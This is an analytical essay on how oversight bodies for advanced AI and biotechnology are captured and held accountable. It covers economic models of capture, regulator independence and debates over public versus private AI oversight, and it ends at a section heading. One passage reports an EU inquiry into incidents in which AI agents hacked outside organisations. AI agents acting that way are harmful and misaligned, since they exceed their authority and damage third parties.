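# Capture and accountability of oversight bodies for advanced AI and biotechnology

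## What oversight bodies do and what it means to capture one

An oversight body is a person or organisation whose job is to check the conduct of others and report or act on it. In advanced AI and high-risk biology, regulators, advisory committees, government testing institutes, committees of scientists, company boards and outside evaluators all do some of this work. Capture is the lasting diversion of such a body from the public interest towards the interests of those it oversees or another special interest. Scholars developed the idea by studying American railways, trucking, airlines and broadcasting, and have only recently begun to apply it to AI.

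In 2026 European officials had to judge the dangers of an AI model that they could examine only if its developer, and then a foreign government, allowed it. In April the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had far-reaching hacking abilities, and it let a small group of mostly American companies use a preview to fix their software. The European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, tried for weeks to get access without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes the Commission's spokesperson, who could only promise access "if needed" once the office's enforcement powers began in August. On 1 June Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported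 that Anthropic was about to give the EU's cybersecurity agency access. A month later the Commission confirmed that the invitation had not led to effective access, following a US export ban (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026).

### Who pays, who appoints and what each body can compel

The table gives the usual arrangement for each type of body. Individual bodies depart from it.

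| Body | Who pays | Who appoints | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator (the EU AI Office; the US programme that licenses laboratories to hold dangerous pathogens) | Taxpayers, sometimes the regulated firms through fees | Government | Information and inspections, backed by fines or loss of permission |
| Advisory committee (the AI Act's Advisory Forum) | Government; members usually keep their main jobs | The government that wants the advice | Nothing |
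| Government testing institute (the UK AI Security Institute) | Taxpayers | Ministers or officials | Usually nothing; developers grant access by agreement |
| Institutional biosafety committee, which reviews its own colleagues' hazardous work | The research institution | The research institution | A halt to an experiment, by withholding approval |
| Self-regulatory organisation, which sets rules for an industry or profession | Its members | Its members, sometimes with outside directors | Whatever members have agreed to, up to expulsion |
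| Company board | The company | Shareholders or existing directors | Any record in the company, and the dismissal of its executives |
| Third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests an AI company's models or practices | The company, donors or a government | Itself, though the company decides whether to let it in | Only what its contract provides |

An oversight body's power and its independence from the organization it oversees do not go together. A company's board can open every file, but the company pays its directors. A testing institute may take no money from a developer but still see only what the developer agrees to show. Some third-party evaluators now have staff with continuing, employee-like access inside a company, which lets them see more but also brings them closer to the company.

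Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had much stronger powers than most oversight bodies. It can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By contrast, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that self-checking is the default in the jurisdictions it covers, for both developers and deployers. Independent checks, where they exist, tend to come at certification rather than during development, and governments have mostly borrowed them from financial supervision or data protection. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, tells licensed financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year.

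### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of capture its modern form in 1971. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can forbid, compel, tax and subsidise, so an established firm has good reason to want that power used in its favour, above all against new competitors. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although the phrase is now closely associated with it.

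Later definitions differ in breadth. Dal Bó's review of the economic literature, *Regulatory Capture* (2006), gives a broad sense and a narrow one. In the broad sense, capture occurs when special interests affect any kind of state intervention, which covers nearly all lobbying. In the narrow sense, it occurs when regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies meant to control them. Carpenter and Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), use a stricter definition, in which an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They use "industry" as shorthand and accept that a union or an activist group could do the same.

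Under their definition, anyone who alleges capture should give a falsifiable account of the public interest and show that policy moved away from it and towards the special interest. They should also show that the special interest worked for that shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The public interest is the difficult part to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from statutes that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. This works tolerably for an old agency with a detailed mandate, but badly for a body that tests AI models under voluntary agreements, because no legislature has defined that body's purpose.

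Most accusations of capture lack evidence of action and intent. Carpenter and Moss cite Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who wrote to a railroad president in 1892 advising him not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, since it would come to share the railroads' views. The letter proves only that one interested observer expected the railroads to capture the commission, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that they did. Evidence that someone benefited is no better, since almost any regulation makes somebody richer and a researcher who looks for beneficiaries will find them. Carpenter and Moss are doubtful about the industry's causal role even in the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct American airline regulator that comes closest to meeting the full standard.

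The test can be applied to the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which Dickinson (2026) presents in *Law Proofing the Future* as an illustration of capture. A property developer had funded a ballot initiative on privacy. Legislators feared that voters would approve it and hurried through a statute instead, relying partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. The statute had vague definitions and exceptions that favoured the industry. The case therefore includes both industry action and a policy favourable to the industry. But Dickinson measures the statute's departure against what voters would probably have chosen, and expressly declines to claim that their choice would have been good policy. Carpenter and Moss allow that the repeated decisions of democratic majorities might serve as a measure of the public interest, but a single vote that never took place is weak evidence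 of it.

Capture also comes in degrees. Under what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, special interests reduce the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or replacing it entirely. The distinction matters for remedies because writers who find capture often go straight to recommending deregulation. Dickinson, for example, wants legislatures to leave AI largely to the general law of contract, tort and fraud. Carpenter and Moss think most capture is probably weak, and they add that deregulation can itself result from capture. In what they call corrosive capture, firms get rules or enforcement weakened below what the legislature intended. Stigler worried instead about incumbents using regulation to shut out rivals. An AI company might want regulation that shuts out rivals, or it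 might want an overseer that does very little, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### How an overseer comes to serve someone else

Material capture works through money, jobs and threats. A firm can fund a politician's campaign or offer an official the prospect of a well-paid job (the "revolving door"). It can also threaten a lawsuit or political retaliation, which may deter even an official who would never take a bribe. Economists have built formal models of both inducements and threats.

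Informational capture needs no inducement. An overseer that depends on those it oversees for facts and expertise comes to see the problem as they describe it. In Dickinson's account, policymakers who know they lack expertise ask the companies that have it, and those companies have an interest in the answer. The companies may then present their own internal procedures as "best practices", which rivals with different designs or less money will struggle to follow. This can happen even if everything the companies say is true. As one countermeasure, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that evaluators be free to report "insufficient evidence" as a finding in its own right. Otherwise a company could pass by withholding the evidence that might have made it fail.

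Cultural capture works through shared background, friendship, status or outlook. After years of dealing with an industry, a regulator may begin to think as the industry does and have trouble imagining another approach, perhaps without noticing the change. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only if, as with other forms, firms deliberately caused it, here by shaping the climate of opinion for private gain. That seems too strict for some purposes. Suppose an AI evaluator trained alongside a developer's staff and cares what they think. The evaluator's reports may favor the developer as reliably as if somebody had planned it, even though nobody did. The wider definition, which counts any lasting diversion whatever its origin, covers this case, but it also makes capture easier to allege and harder to refute.

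Politicians can capture an overseer too. A minister might press a testing institute to withhold an unfavourable result, or a regulator to spare a company that the government regards as a national champion. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, treat the state as a partner of large AI companies in capture, and not only as its victim. But elected politicians are supposed to direct public bodies, which makes political capture hard to identify. As a partial guide, Carpenter and Moss say that deregulation by electorally sanctioned means is less likely to be capture than deregulation that an agency begins by itself. By the same reasoning, a legislature that openly narrows an agency's mandate is governing, while a minister who privately tells officials to ignore the mandate is doing something closer to capture.

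Groups other than AI developers also have reasons to capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to those whose livelihoods AI may threaten, including teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, who might want a central AI regulator to protect them from competition. A regulator could therefore be hostile to every AI developer and still be captured by another group.

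### Failures that are not capture

An oversight body that never heard from industry would know very little about what it oversees. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats industry participation as an important part of making policy, and capture as the point where private welfare takes priority over public welfare. Some bodies openly give industry a formal role. In November 2026 the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs, one from a civil society organisation to represent non-commercial views and one from a Portuguese AI analytics company to represent commercial ones (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This arrangement does not suggest capture, but repeated decisions that followed the commercial view against the forum's own stated purpose would begin to suggest it.

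An incompetent overseer can make the same bad decision as a captured one. The pattern over many decisions is better evidence of capture, because an incompetent overseer should sometimes err against the industry. From the outside, underfunding can also look like capture. Days before the AI Office's new powers took effect, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If that unit misses a dangerous model, its size may be enough to explain the failure. That explanation is incomplete if companies lobbied to keep the unit small, because corrosive capture can work by limiting an overseer's budget.

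Capture requires something consistent or repeated, so a single corrupt inspector is a matter for the police rather than a case of capture. Capture can also outlast the people involved. If the agency dismisses the inspector and the next three behave the same way, the problem lies in the job itself. Carpenter and Moss also describe a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and later left for a senior job with a regulated company. They consider capture plausible in that case but unproved.

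Because capture is hard to prove, many rules target conflicts of interest instead. A conflict of interest is a financial, career or personal stake that could bias an overseer's judgement, whether or not it does. Disclosure and recusal (standing aside from the decision) can address a shareholding without anyone having to prove that it biased the overseer. *Key Institutional Considerations* warns that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. An evaluator can't give up a conviction about whether AI is dangerous as easily as they could sell shares.

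### Independence and accountability

An overseer is independent when those it oversees do not control its funding, appointments, dismissals, access to information or publications. A body can be independent in some of these respects but not others. An institute with a secure public budget is still dependent if a company chooses which models it may see. A regulator with full powers of inspection is also dependent if a minister can dismiss its head for an unwelcome report. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its top rating only to bodies that have broad powers to investigate, enforce and make rules, and whose independence is guaranteed in statute or structure. It places political and corporate influence under the same heading.

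*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates authority over the design of a test from authority over the computing power, data, funding and model access the test needs. It counts a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while the grant lasts, but free credits from a provider as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. In a 2025 joint exercise by national AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Across twelve African projects and three such exercises, evaluators who designed tests without controlling the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which includes the ability to continue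 without a provider's approval. The cases still show how often evaluators are named on a report over which they have very little control.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. Consequences range from fines to a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament acts on it. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only providing information. Publishing documents is not enough either, because a forum may never examine them.

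The AI Office's dealings with companies show the difference between receiving information and holding a company to account. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays an October Euronews report that the office had sent the two companies requests about incidents in which their AI agents hacked outside organisations. The office sent them after judging the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient. A request from a body that can fine the recipient comes much closer to Bovens's definition of accountability than a volunteered document, which only provides information. However, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The office must also answer for its own conduct. It briefs the Advisory Forum on its enforcement work, but on Bovens's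 terms this is consultation, because the forum cannot impose consequences. Other bodies have to hold the office to account, chiefly the European Parliament, the courts and the auditors.

Independence and accountability can conflict because they often depend on the same powers. A parliament that sets an agency's budget each year can use it to punish the agency for idleness, or for investigating a company that employs many voters. If nobody can remove the agency's head, the head is safe from threats of dismissal but also stays in office after growing lazy or too friendly with the industry. Carpenter and Moss note that corrosion inside an agency often comes with greater independence from the legislature and weaker fidelity to the statute. Confidentiality creates a similar conflict, because an evaluator that promises secrecy in return for deep access to a model may learn a great deal but be unable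 to explain its verdict to anyone.

### Why AI and high-risk biology are exposed

Dickinson finds three conditions in AI that favour capture: fast innovation, an information gap between industry and government, and the concentration of resources. Agencies struggle to recruit specialists whose knowledge is current. Even a well-staffed agency lacks what companies learn from running their systems, such as how users behave and how engineers adjust a model after release. A regulator's knowledge soon becomes outdated, so it has to keep going back to the companies.

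Secrecy widens the gap. Developers decide who may test their models and how much access testers get, and Adan and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. An evaluator that wants to test a developer's next model therefore has a reason to be tactful about the current one. Because only a handful of companies build the most capable systems, an evaluator that offends one of them has few others to work with. These companies can also pay for lobbyists, lawyers and technical staff on a scale that few public bodies can match.

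High-risk biology fits this description less well. Expertise is scarce there too, and the people best able to judge a dangerous experiment are often colleagues or competitors of the scientist proposing it. Secrecy has an additional, legitimate motive, since publishing a hazardous method in full might help someone repeat it. But the work is spread across many universities and institutes, and money is concentrated largely among its funders. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health pays for much of the country's biomedical research and also writes the biosafety guidelines that its grantees must follow.

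## Economic models of capture

In any single decision, the people an oversight body checks usually have far more at stake than any one member of the public. Economists start from that difference and treat capture as a bargain in which an industry offers politicians or officials something they want. They then work out when both sides would accept and what would make one of them refuse.

### Concentrated gains and scattered costs

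Suppose a rule costs each of ten million households 2 dollars a year and transfers the money to five firms. Each firm gains 4 million dollars a year and can afford lobbyists to defend the rule. For a household, an evening spent reading about the rule is worth more than the money it could hope to save. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, argues that voting does little to correct this. Voters can't decide each policy separately, the way travellers choose between train and plane for each trip. They elect representatives who settle hundreds of questions, most of which barely affect any given voter, so most voters sensibly stay ignorant of most of them.

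Politicians need votes and money. An organised industry can provide both, through campaign contributions, fund-raising or jobs for party workers, and politicians give favourable regulation in return. A representative who turns down ten large industries gives all ten a reason to back someone else, while most of the people who benefit from the refusals never hear about them.

Industries with this sort of influence often seek something other than cash from the government, because cash would attract newcomers to share it. Stigler expects them to seek barriers to new competitors, curbs on substitutes and government-enforced prices. By his figures, American quotas on imported oil cost consumers at least 5 billion dollars a year. A cash subsidy of 2.5 billion would have benefited the industry just as much, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refiner.

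Stigler's best evidence comes from state limits on the size and weight of trucks. Every American state had such limits by the early 1930s, when the railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where the railroads carried freight over long distances, and so faced less competition from them, where more farms had trucks, and where the roads were better. Together these factors accounted for half of the variation in the limits on four-wheeled trucks, but only a quarter of the variation for six-wheeled trucks. His evidence from when states began to license eleven occupations was weaker. More than half of the estimates were statistically insignificant, and he conceded that the results were not robust.

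The farmers' influence on truck limits suggests that the railroads were not the only group with influence over legislators. Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) presents a formal version of Stigler's theory that allows for opposition. A politician who moves more money to an industry wins more support from it, but also provokes the people who pay, and someone must spend part of the proceeds on quieting them. The politician stops when the next dollar would lose as much support as it gained, so the industry gets less than it would choose. In the example above, nobody organises against a rule that costs each household 2 dollars, but somebody probably would if it cost 200 dollars.

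Posner's *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974) judged the economists' version of capture the most promising available, but found significant weaknesses in its theory and evidence. A later critique in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the faults of Stigler's article. Peltzman himself sees a large gap in the theory. He writes in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) that industries have often fought the creation of the regulation they were supposed to have acquired, including the labour reforms of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s. The theory better explains what happens once the regulator exists and the industry has learned to work with it.

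In 1970 and 1971, Peltzman worked for President Nixon's economic advisers on a plan to let railroads and truckers compete more freely. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against it, while the railroads and shippers, who stood to gain, did little. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, told the group that the plan would frighten too many members of Congress, and the plan was dropped. As president a few years later, Ford made the same reform his advisers' first priority, and within five years Congress had enacted all of it. Stigler's theory explains the defeat well, but to explain the reversal Peltzman has to bring in inflation and the mounting cost of rescuing bankrupt railroads, which had made the old arrangement politically unbearable.

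### An overseer who can hide evidence

In Stigler's account, politicians and industry deal with each other directly. Most oversight bodies stand between the two, and they know things that the politicians don't. Jean Tirole modelled such a go-between in 1986. Laffont and Tirole applied the idea to regulators in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; final version published 1991).

Their model has three levels: Congress, an agency and a monopoly firm. Congress pays the firm to produce something and wants to pay no more than it must. The firm knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run, but Congress does not, so an efficient firm can pose as an inefficient one, collect a payment meant to cover high costs and keep the difference. The agency investigates and, with some fixed probability, finds proof of the firm's true costs. It can show this proof to Congress or pretend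 to have found nothing, but it cannot forge proof.

The firm will reward the agency for silence only if the proof would hurt the firm. Laffont and Tirole list rewards other than bribes, such as future jobs, personal friendships, holding back public criticism of the agency's management, and campaign money for politicians with influence over the agency. The agency gains less from these favours than the firm gives up to provide them, because they are poor substitutes for cash and both sides may have to hide them.

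Write V for what silence is worth to the firm, and k for what the overseer gets out of each unit the firm spends. The firm will spend at most V, so its best offer is worth kV to the overseer. Let R be the reward that the government pays for producing evidence, on top of the ordinary salary. The overseer has no reason to collude as long as

R ≥ kV.

Laffont and Tirole write k as 1/(1+λ), where λ is the extra cost to the firm of getting one dollar's worth of favour to the agency. The same condition applies when the firm is hiding a product flaw instead of its efficiency. If hiding the flaw is worth 100 to the firm and each unit it spends on favours is worth 0.5 to the overseer, the firm can offer the overseer at most 50 without spending more than the secret is worth. Reporting the flaw must therefore pay the overseer at least 50.

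The government pays a reward of 50 only when an inspection turns up evidence. If that happens in one inspection out of ten, the average cost is 5 per inspection. Laffont and Tirole also count the agency's gain as part of social welfare, so the net loss to society comes only from raising the money through taxes. They put that loss at roughly 30 cents per dollar for the United States, or 15 for each reward.

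The government can also reduce V. If silence is worth only 60 to the firm, the necessary reward falls to 30. In the model, Congress does this by moving the firm towards a contract that reimburses its costs, so that an efficient firm gains little by posing as inefficient. But such a contract also gives an inefficient firm little reason to cut its costs. The public then pays for the threat of collusion through waste and higher prices, even though no favours are exchanged. Tirole had compared visible collusion to the tip of an iceberg, and the rules designed to prevent it to the larger part under water. Finding no bribes therefore does not show that capture has no effect.

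A second overseer makes honesty cheaper. Suppose an auditor exposes the deal with probability 0.3, and exposure costs the overseer both the favour and a penalty of 50. Silence now brings the favour with probability 0.7 and the penalty with probability 0.3, so it is worth

0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 50 = 20.

The required reward falls from 50 to 20. Half of that fall comes from the chance of losing the favour and half from the penalty, so the reward would have to be 35 for an overseer whom nobody can punish, for example because she has already left. If the auditor caught half of all deals, the government would need no reward. These savings assume that the firm can't buy the auditor too, and that the auditor doesn't depend on the first overseer for the facts.

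Outside groups can sometimes do the auditor's job. A companion paper, *Regulatory Institutions* (Laffont and Tirole 1988), considers a regulator who may side with the industry and a public hearing at which advocacy groups can challenge the proposed rule. But the main paper warns against assuming that rival pressures cancel out. It considers a case in which production causes pollution and local residents can also win over the agency. When Congress has proof that a firm is inefficient, it can give that firm strong incentives to cut costs, and output rises. Without proof, it settles for weaker incentives, and output stays low. Residents who want less pollution therefore benefit when Congress lacks proof, as does an efficient firm that wants to hide its costs. Congress responds by narrowing the gap between the two levels of output, which also raises the efficient firm's profit. Consumers who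 want high output have no such power, because the agency in this model can only withhold evidence, which keeps output low. The shared interest between residents and the efficient firm may break down when Congress can credibly shut the firm, because pressure from the residents can then make closure the better policy.

To keep the model tractable, Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress is benevolent, which they call an oversimplification. The model therefore cannot represent a minister who wants the evidence buried. They also take the agency's effort as given. An inspector can avoid choosing between a reward and a favour by not looking, and the condition above does not prevent this.

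Models of capture that assume an overseer has proof it can either reveal or hide fit many AI evaluations poorly, because the dispute is over what a test result means. For such cases, economists have modelled a softer kind of capture, in which the firm produces the information and the regulator passes it on. The firm doesn't need to pay the regulator to suppress an audit, because the firm's version is the only one available.

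### The prospect of an industry job

*Rethinking Regulatory Capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2012) separates models in which a firm pays a regulator from those in which it offers a future job. Models of collusion can easily treat the job as a favour that the firm delivers later. On this account, officials go easy on companies that might hire them. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defence, who warned that military procurement officers might damage their chances of a second career by dealing too firmly with contractors.

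The opposite prediction is just as easy to derive. Companies want capable people, and an official can show capability by finding what others missed. An inspector who hopes to move to industry would then have reason to be thorough and to learn the technology well. Suppose the company under inspection can offer her a job worth 50 to her in return for silence, while exposing a difficult flaw would raise her chance of another job, worth 200 to her, by 20 percentage points. That increase is worth 40, so the government would need to add a reward of just over 10 to make reporting the better choice. A complete ban on industry jobs would remove both the temptation to stay silent and this incentive to report, and it would probably deter some good candidates from becoming inspectors.

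The two accounts predict different careers for overseers. If the hope of a job makes overseers lenient, the lenient ones should get better offers, and their leniency should favour likely employers. If companies hire for skill, strict and competent overseers should do at least as well. Researchers can check this against employment records. Even if companies do hire for skill, that skill may not serve the public. An official can make herself valuable by writing rules so intricate that companies need her to interpret them.

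*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models capture as a repeated game between a firm and a benevolent policymaker. The policymaker relies on an agency whose experts serve only briefly and can sometimes hide what they find. Because the firm outlasts the experts, it can build a reputation among them. New experts cannot see whether the firm secretly bribed their predecessors, but they can see where those predecessors went to work. The policymaker wants to deter collusion without making experts miss out on attractive careers. One way is to restrict job offers only for experts who cleared the firm. Experts who reported damaging evidence could still take the job, since nobody would suspect that it was a reward for silence.

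### Paying private regulators to be vigilant

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) applies game theory to a proposed market in which governments set safety targets and AI companies must hire private regulators to show that they meet the targets. Good testing costs money, and the government cannot see directly which regulators do it. If all regulators received the same flat fee, careless ones would make more profit than careful ones.

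In the model, each regulator first chooses whether to invest in high-quality testing. In the main example, this testing costs 1 and gives a careful regulator a 0.6 probability of catching an unsafe company. Careless regulators, who don't invest, catch nobody. AI companies see the regulator's choice before they act, and they can always be safe, always cut corners, or be safe only when they face a careful regulator. Cutting corners speeds up development but risks disaster, and a regulator who catches a company slows it down. Regulators and companies mostly copy their most successful peers and occasionally try something new. Bova and colleagues then calculate how much time the system spends in each combination of strategies.

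They compare two ways of paying. A bounty goes to a regulator for catching unsafe companies. What they call a vigilant incentive goes to every regulator, except that the government takes it back when it discovers unsafe conduct that the regulator missed. With a payment of 1.2, their formulas give a regulator these profits:

| What the companies do | Bounty: careful regulator | Bounty: careless regulator | Vigilant: careful regulator | Vigilant: careless regulator |
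|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The vigilant payment is the better scheme because it works in the bottom row, where the bounty fails. Under the bounty, a regulator who invests in good testing deters companies from cutting corners, so she has no violations to catch. She then stops investing, and the companies cut corners again. A bigger bounty doesn't help, since the careful regulator never collects it. The vigilant payment rewards her for the deterrence itself, and it works in this row as long as it exceeds the cost of good testing, which is 1.

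Vigilant pay does not keep everyone careful permanently. If companies become safe out of habit, the top row applies and careless regulators earn more, so standards slip until unsafe conduct returns. If companies cut corners whatever the regulator does, careful regulators lose money and give up. The government could keep them going by raising the payment above about 2.8, but they would then also slow down companies whose risks were small enough for society to accept, which Bova and colleagues count as overregulation. Overregulation is also why their market outperforms direct government regulation in the model. They assume that a government regulator keeps testing at full strength everywhere, including where society would prefer faster development, whereas private regulators who cannot deter anyone stop trying. Readers who think the risks of AI are large will see less merit in regulators giving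 up, and Bova and colleagues find that overregulation matters little once the harm to outsiders is large enough.

Like the auditor in the earlier example, the government in the vigilant scheme must be able to discover what the private regulators missed. Bova and colleagues accept that it must be able to monitor advanced AI independently. They argue that government and private regulators complement each other, but do not otherwise explain why a government that could monitor AI reliably would need private regulators for the same task.

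They also state that they do not model capture. They acknowledge that a company might reward a regulator for approving its systems, and that the prize for reaching the market first could outweigh anything the government offers. Adding such a reward to their figures shows that a small one would be enough to change the regulator's choice. In the bottom row, a careful regulator earns 0.2 and a careless one earns nothing, so any favour worth more than 0.2 makes carelessness the better choice. The winning company's prize in the same simulations is worth 100 per period. If a favour is again worth half as much to the regulator as the company spends on it, the company could provide a large enough favour for less than half of one per cent of the prize. The government would then have to raise its payment to cover the favour as well as the cost of testing.

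### Capture without a bargain

All these models assume an overseer who knows what she has found and what she could get for ignoring it. They can treat friendship only as another incentive, and Laffont and Tirole list personal relationships among the incentives for officials to treat an industry kindly. That fits an official who knowingly spares a friend, but not one who sees the same test result as the company's engineers and sincerely agrees with them that it is harmless. The company has offered her nothing, so the government has no offer to outbid. A reward of 50 for reporting flaws won't lead her to report one, because she doesn't think she has seen any.

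Adding a second overseer may not help much if he learned the subject in the same laboratories as the first. His chance of catching her mistake might then be far below 0.3, however honest he is, and a larger penalty would only punish her for an error she could not recognise. Bova and colleagues mention this kind of groupthink as a danger, since the people qualified to regulate AI are often those qualified to build it. They suggest that a market with many private regulators would still be harder to capture than a single agency. That is plausible for bribery, since a company would have to bribe most of them, but much less convincing if the regulators all hired their staff from the same few companies.

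## Arguments over who should oversee

Economic models can estimate what it costs to keep an overseer honest, but they can't determine whether the overseer should be a civil servant, a scientist or an employee of an industry body. That choice became urgent in the United States in 2026, when several AI companies and the Treasury secretary began promoting a formal body to oversee the most capable models. Most of the writing on who should oversee them is advocacy, and much of it relies on comparisons with finance.

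### A public agency with power to compel

Unlike a voluntary promise, a legal duty still binds a company when complying becomes expensive. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes a similar case against President Trump's AI accord in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), objecting that it lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In *Fear Itself*, Wilkins (2026) criticises AI companies for warning the public about their technology and then asking for more room to regulate themselves. She wants democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society. According to Lawfare, 80% of American adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if progress slows, though this does not show whether they would prefer an agency to other kinds of public regulation.

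Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, make the best argument for public control, although they prefer a different remedy. They point out that some safety standards need no vote. When the Franklin Institute, a private body, issued standards for steam boilers in 1836, boilers had been blowing up on riverboats and everyone wanted that to stop. But people disagree about how much discrimination to tolerate in a hiring system, or how much risk to accept in return for faster innovation. Governments have mostly left such choices to private standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose technical committees consist largely of employees of the companies that will adopt the standards. To read the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by summer 2022, Hadfield and Clark had to pay about 2,500 dollars and agree not to share them.

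Critics of an AI agency doubt that it could hire the people it needs. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. He concedes that Congress could in theory let an agency pay that much, but says it does not write such statutes. The courts have also weakened American agencies. *Governing AI Without Agencies* notes that when companies challenge an agency's reading of its own statute, judges usually no longer have to defer to the agency. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can also dismiss the heads of formerly independent agencies. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, therefore expects the White House to control any AI regulator and prefers independent standard-setting and auditing.

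The objection that governments cannot hire enough experts is weaker than it looks. Dean Ball, who opposes a central regulator, accepts in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the British and American AI safety institutes recruited able experts despite the drawbacks of government work. But those institutes are small, and a full regulator would need many more such people. Governments can also write technical rules. A Chinese standard for generative AI requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. Hadfield and Clark write that nobody yet knows how the standard affects the quality or cost of the models.

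The objection about presidential control is harder to answer. Voters can remove a president but not an industry board. But a president who tells an agency to spare a favoured developer is unlikely to announce it, so voters may never have the chance to object.

### The case against a central regulator

Ball asks why people who distrust monopolies everywhere else accept one in regulation. He thinks technology firms have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and he worries more about the professions that AI threatens. A profession might persuade the regulator to require that one of its licensed members review any AI output that competes with its work. He thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

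He also doubts that Congress would fund the agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips, lacks money and works with outdated computer systems, even though those controls have support in both parties. Finally, he argues that companies will share sensitive information more readily with a neutral private body than with a regulator that might use it against them. That may be true of research on common safety problems, but the same argument would count against any effective overseer, because an overseer that can never use what it learns against a company has little power over it.

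The commentator Erick Erickson is much more suspicious of the AI companies in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the leading developers slow down together, and suggested that the US government mediate or enable the discussions for antitrust reasons. Erickson takes this as a sign that the dominant firms want official cover for a cartel. He recalls that the Civil Aeronautics Board did not approve one new trunk airline in 40 years. But the request is poor evidence of attempted capture, because competition law restricts such agreements whatever the motive, and a company that sincerely wanted to slow down would need the same permission.

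Erickson's point about costs is stronger. An audit costs about the same whatever the size of the company. If it costs 5 million dollars, that is 0.05 percent of the budget of a developer spending 10 billion a year, but a tenth of the budget of a start-up with 50 million. Thomas replies that such costs are trivial compared with the cost of the computing power needed to build a frontier model, and he would cover only developers with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Only a handful of models now pass that threshold. Ball's paper suggests this may not last, because such a threshold will catch much smaller developers as computing gets cheaper. Thomas would have a government supervisor revise the threshold, so that incumbents could not set it to suit themselves.

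The two critics also disagree about what should replace the regulator. Erickson wants companies to be liable for the harm their products do, because liability grows with the harm and does not punish a firm for being small. Ball wants to shield certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. He argues that judges and juries with no expertise would end up writing the first real safety standards. He also says that only about half of the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Relying on liability alone has another problem: a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to be careful once the damage would exceed that amount.

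### Scientists policing themselves

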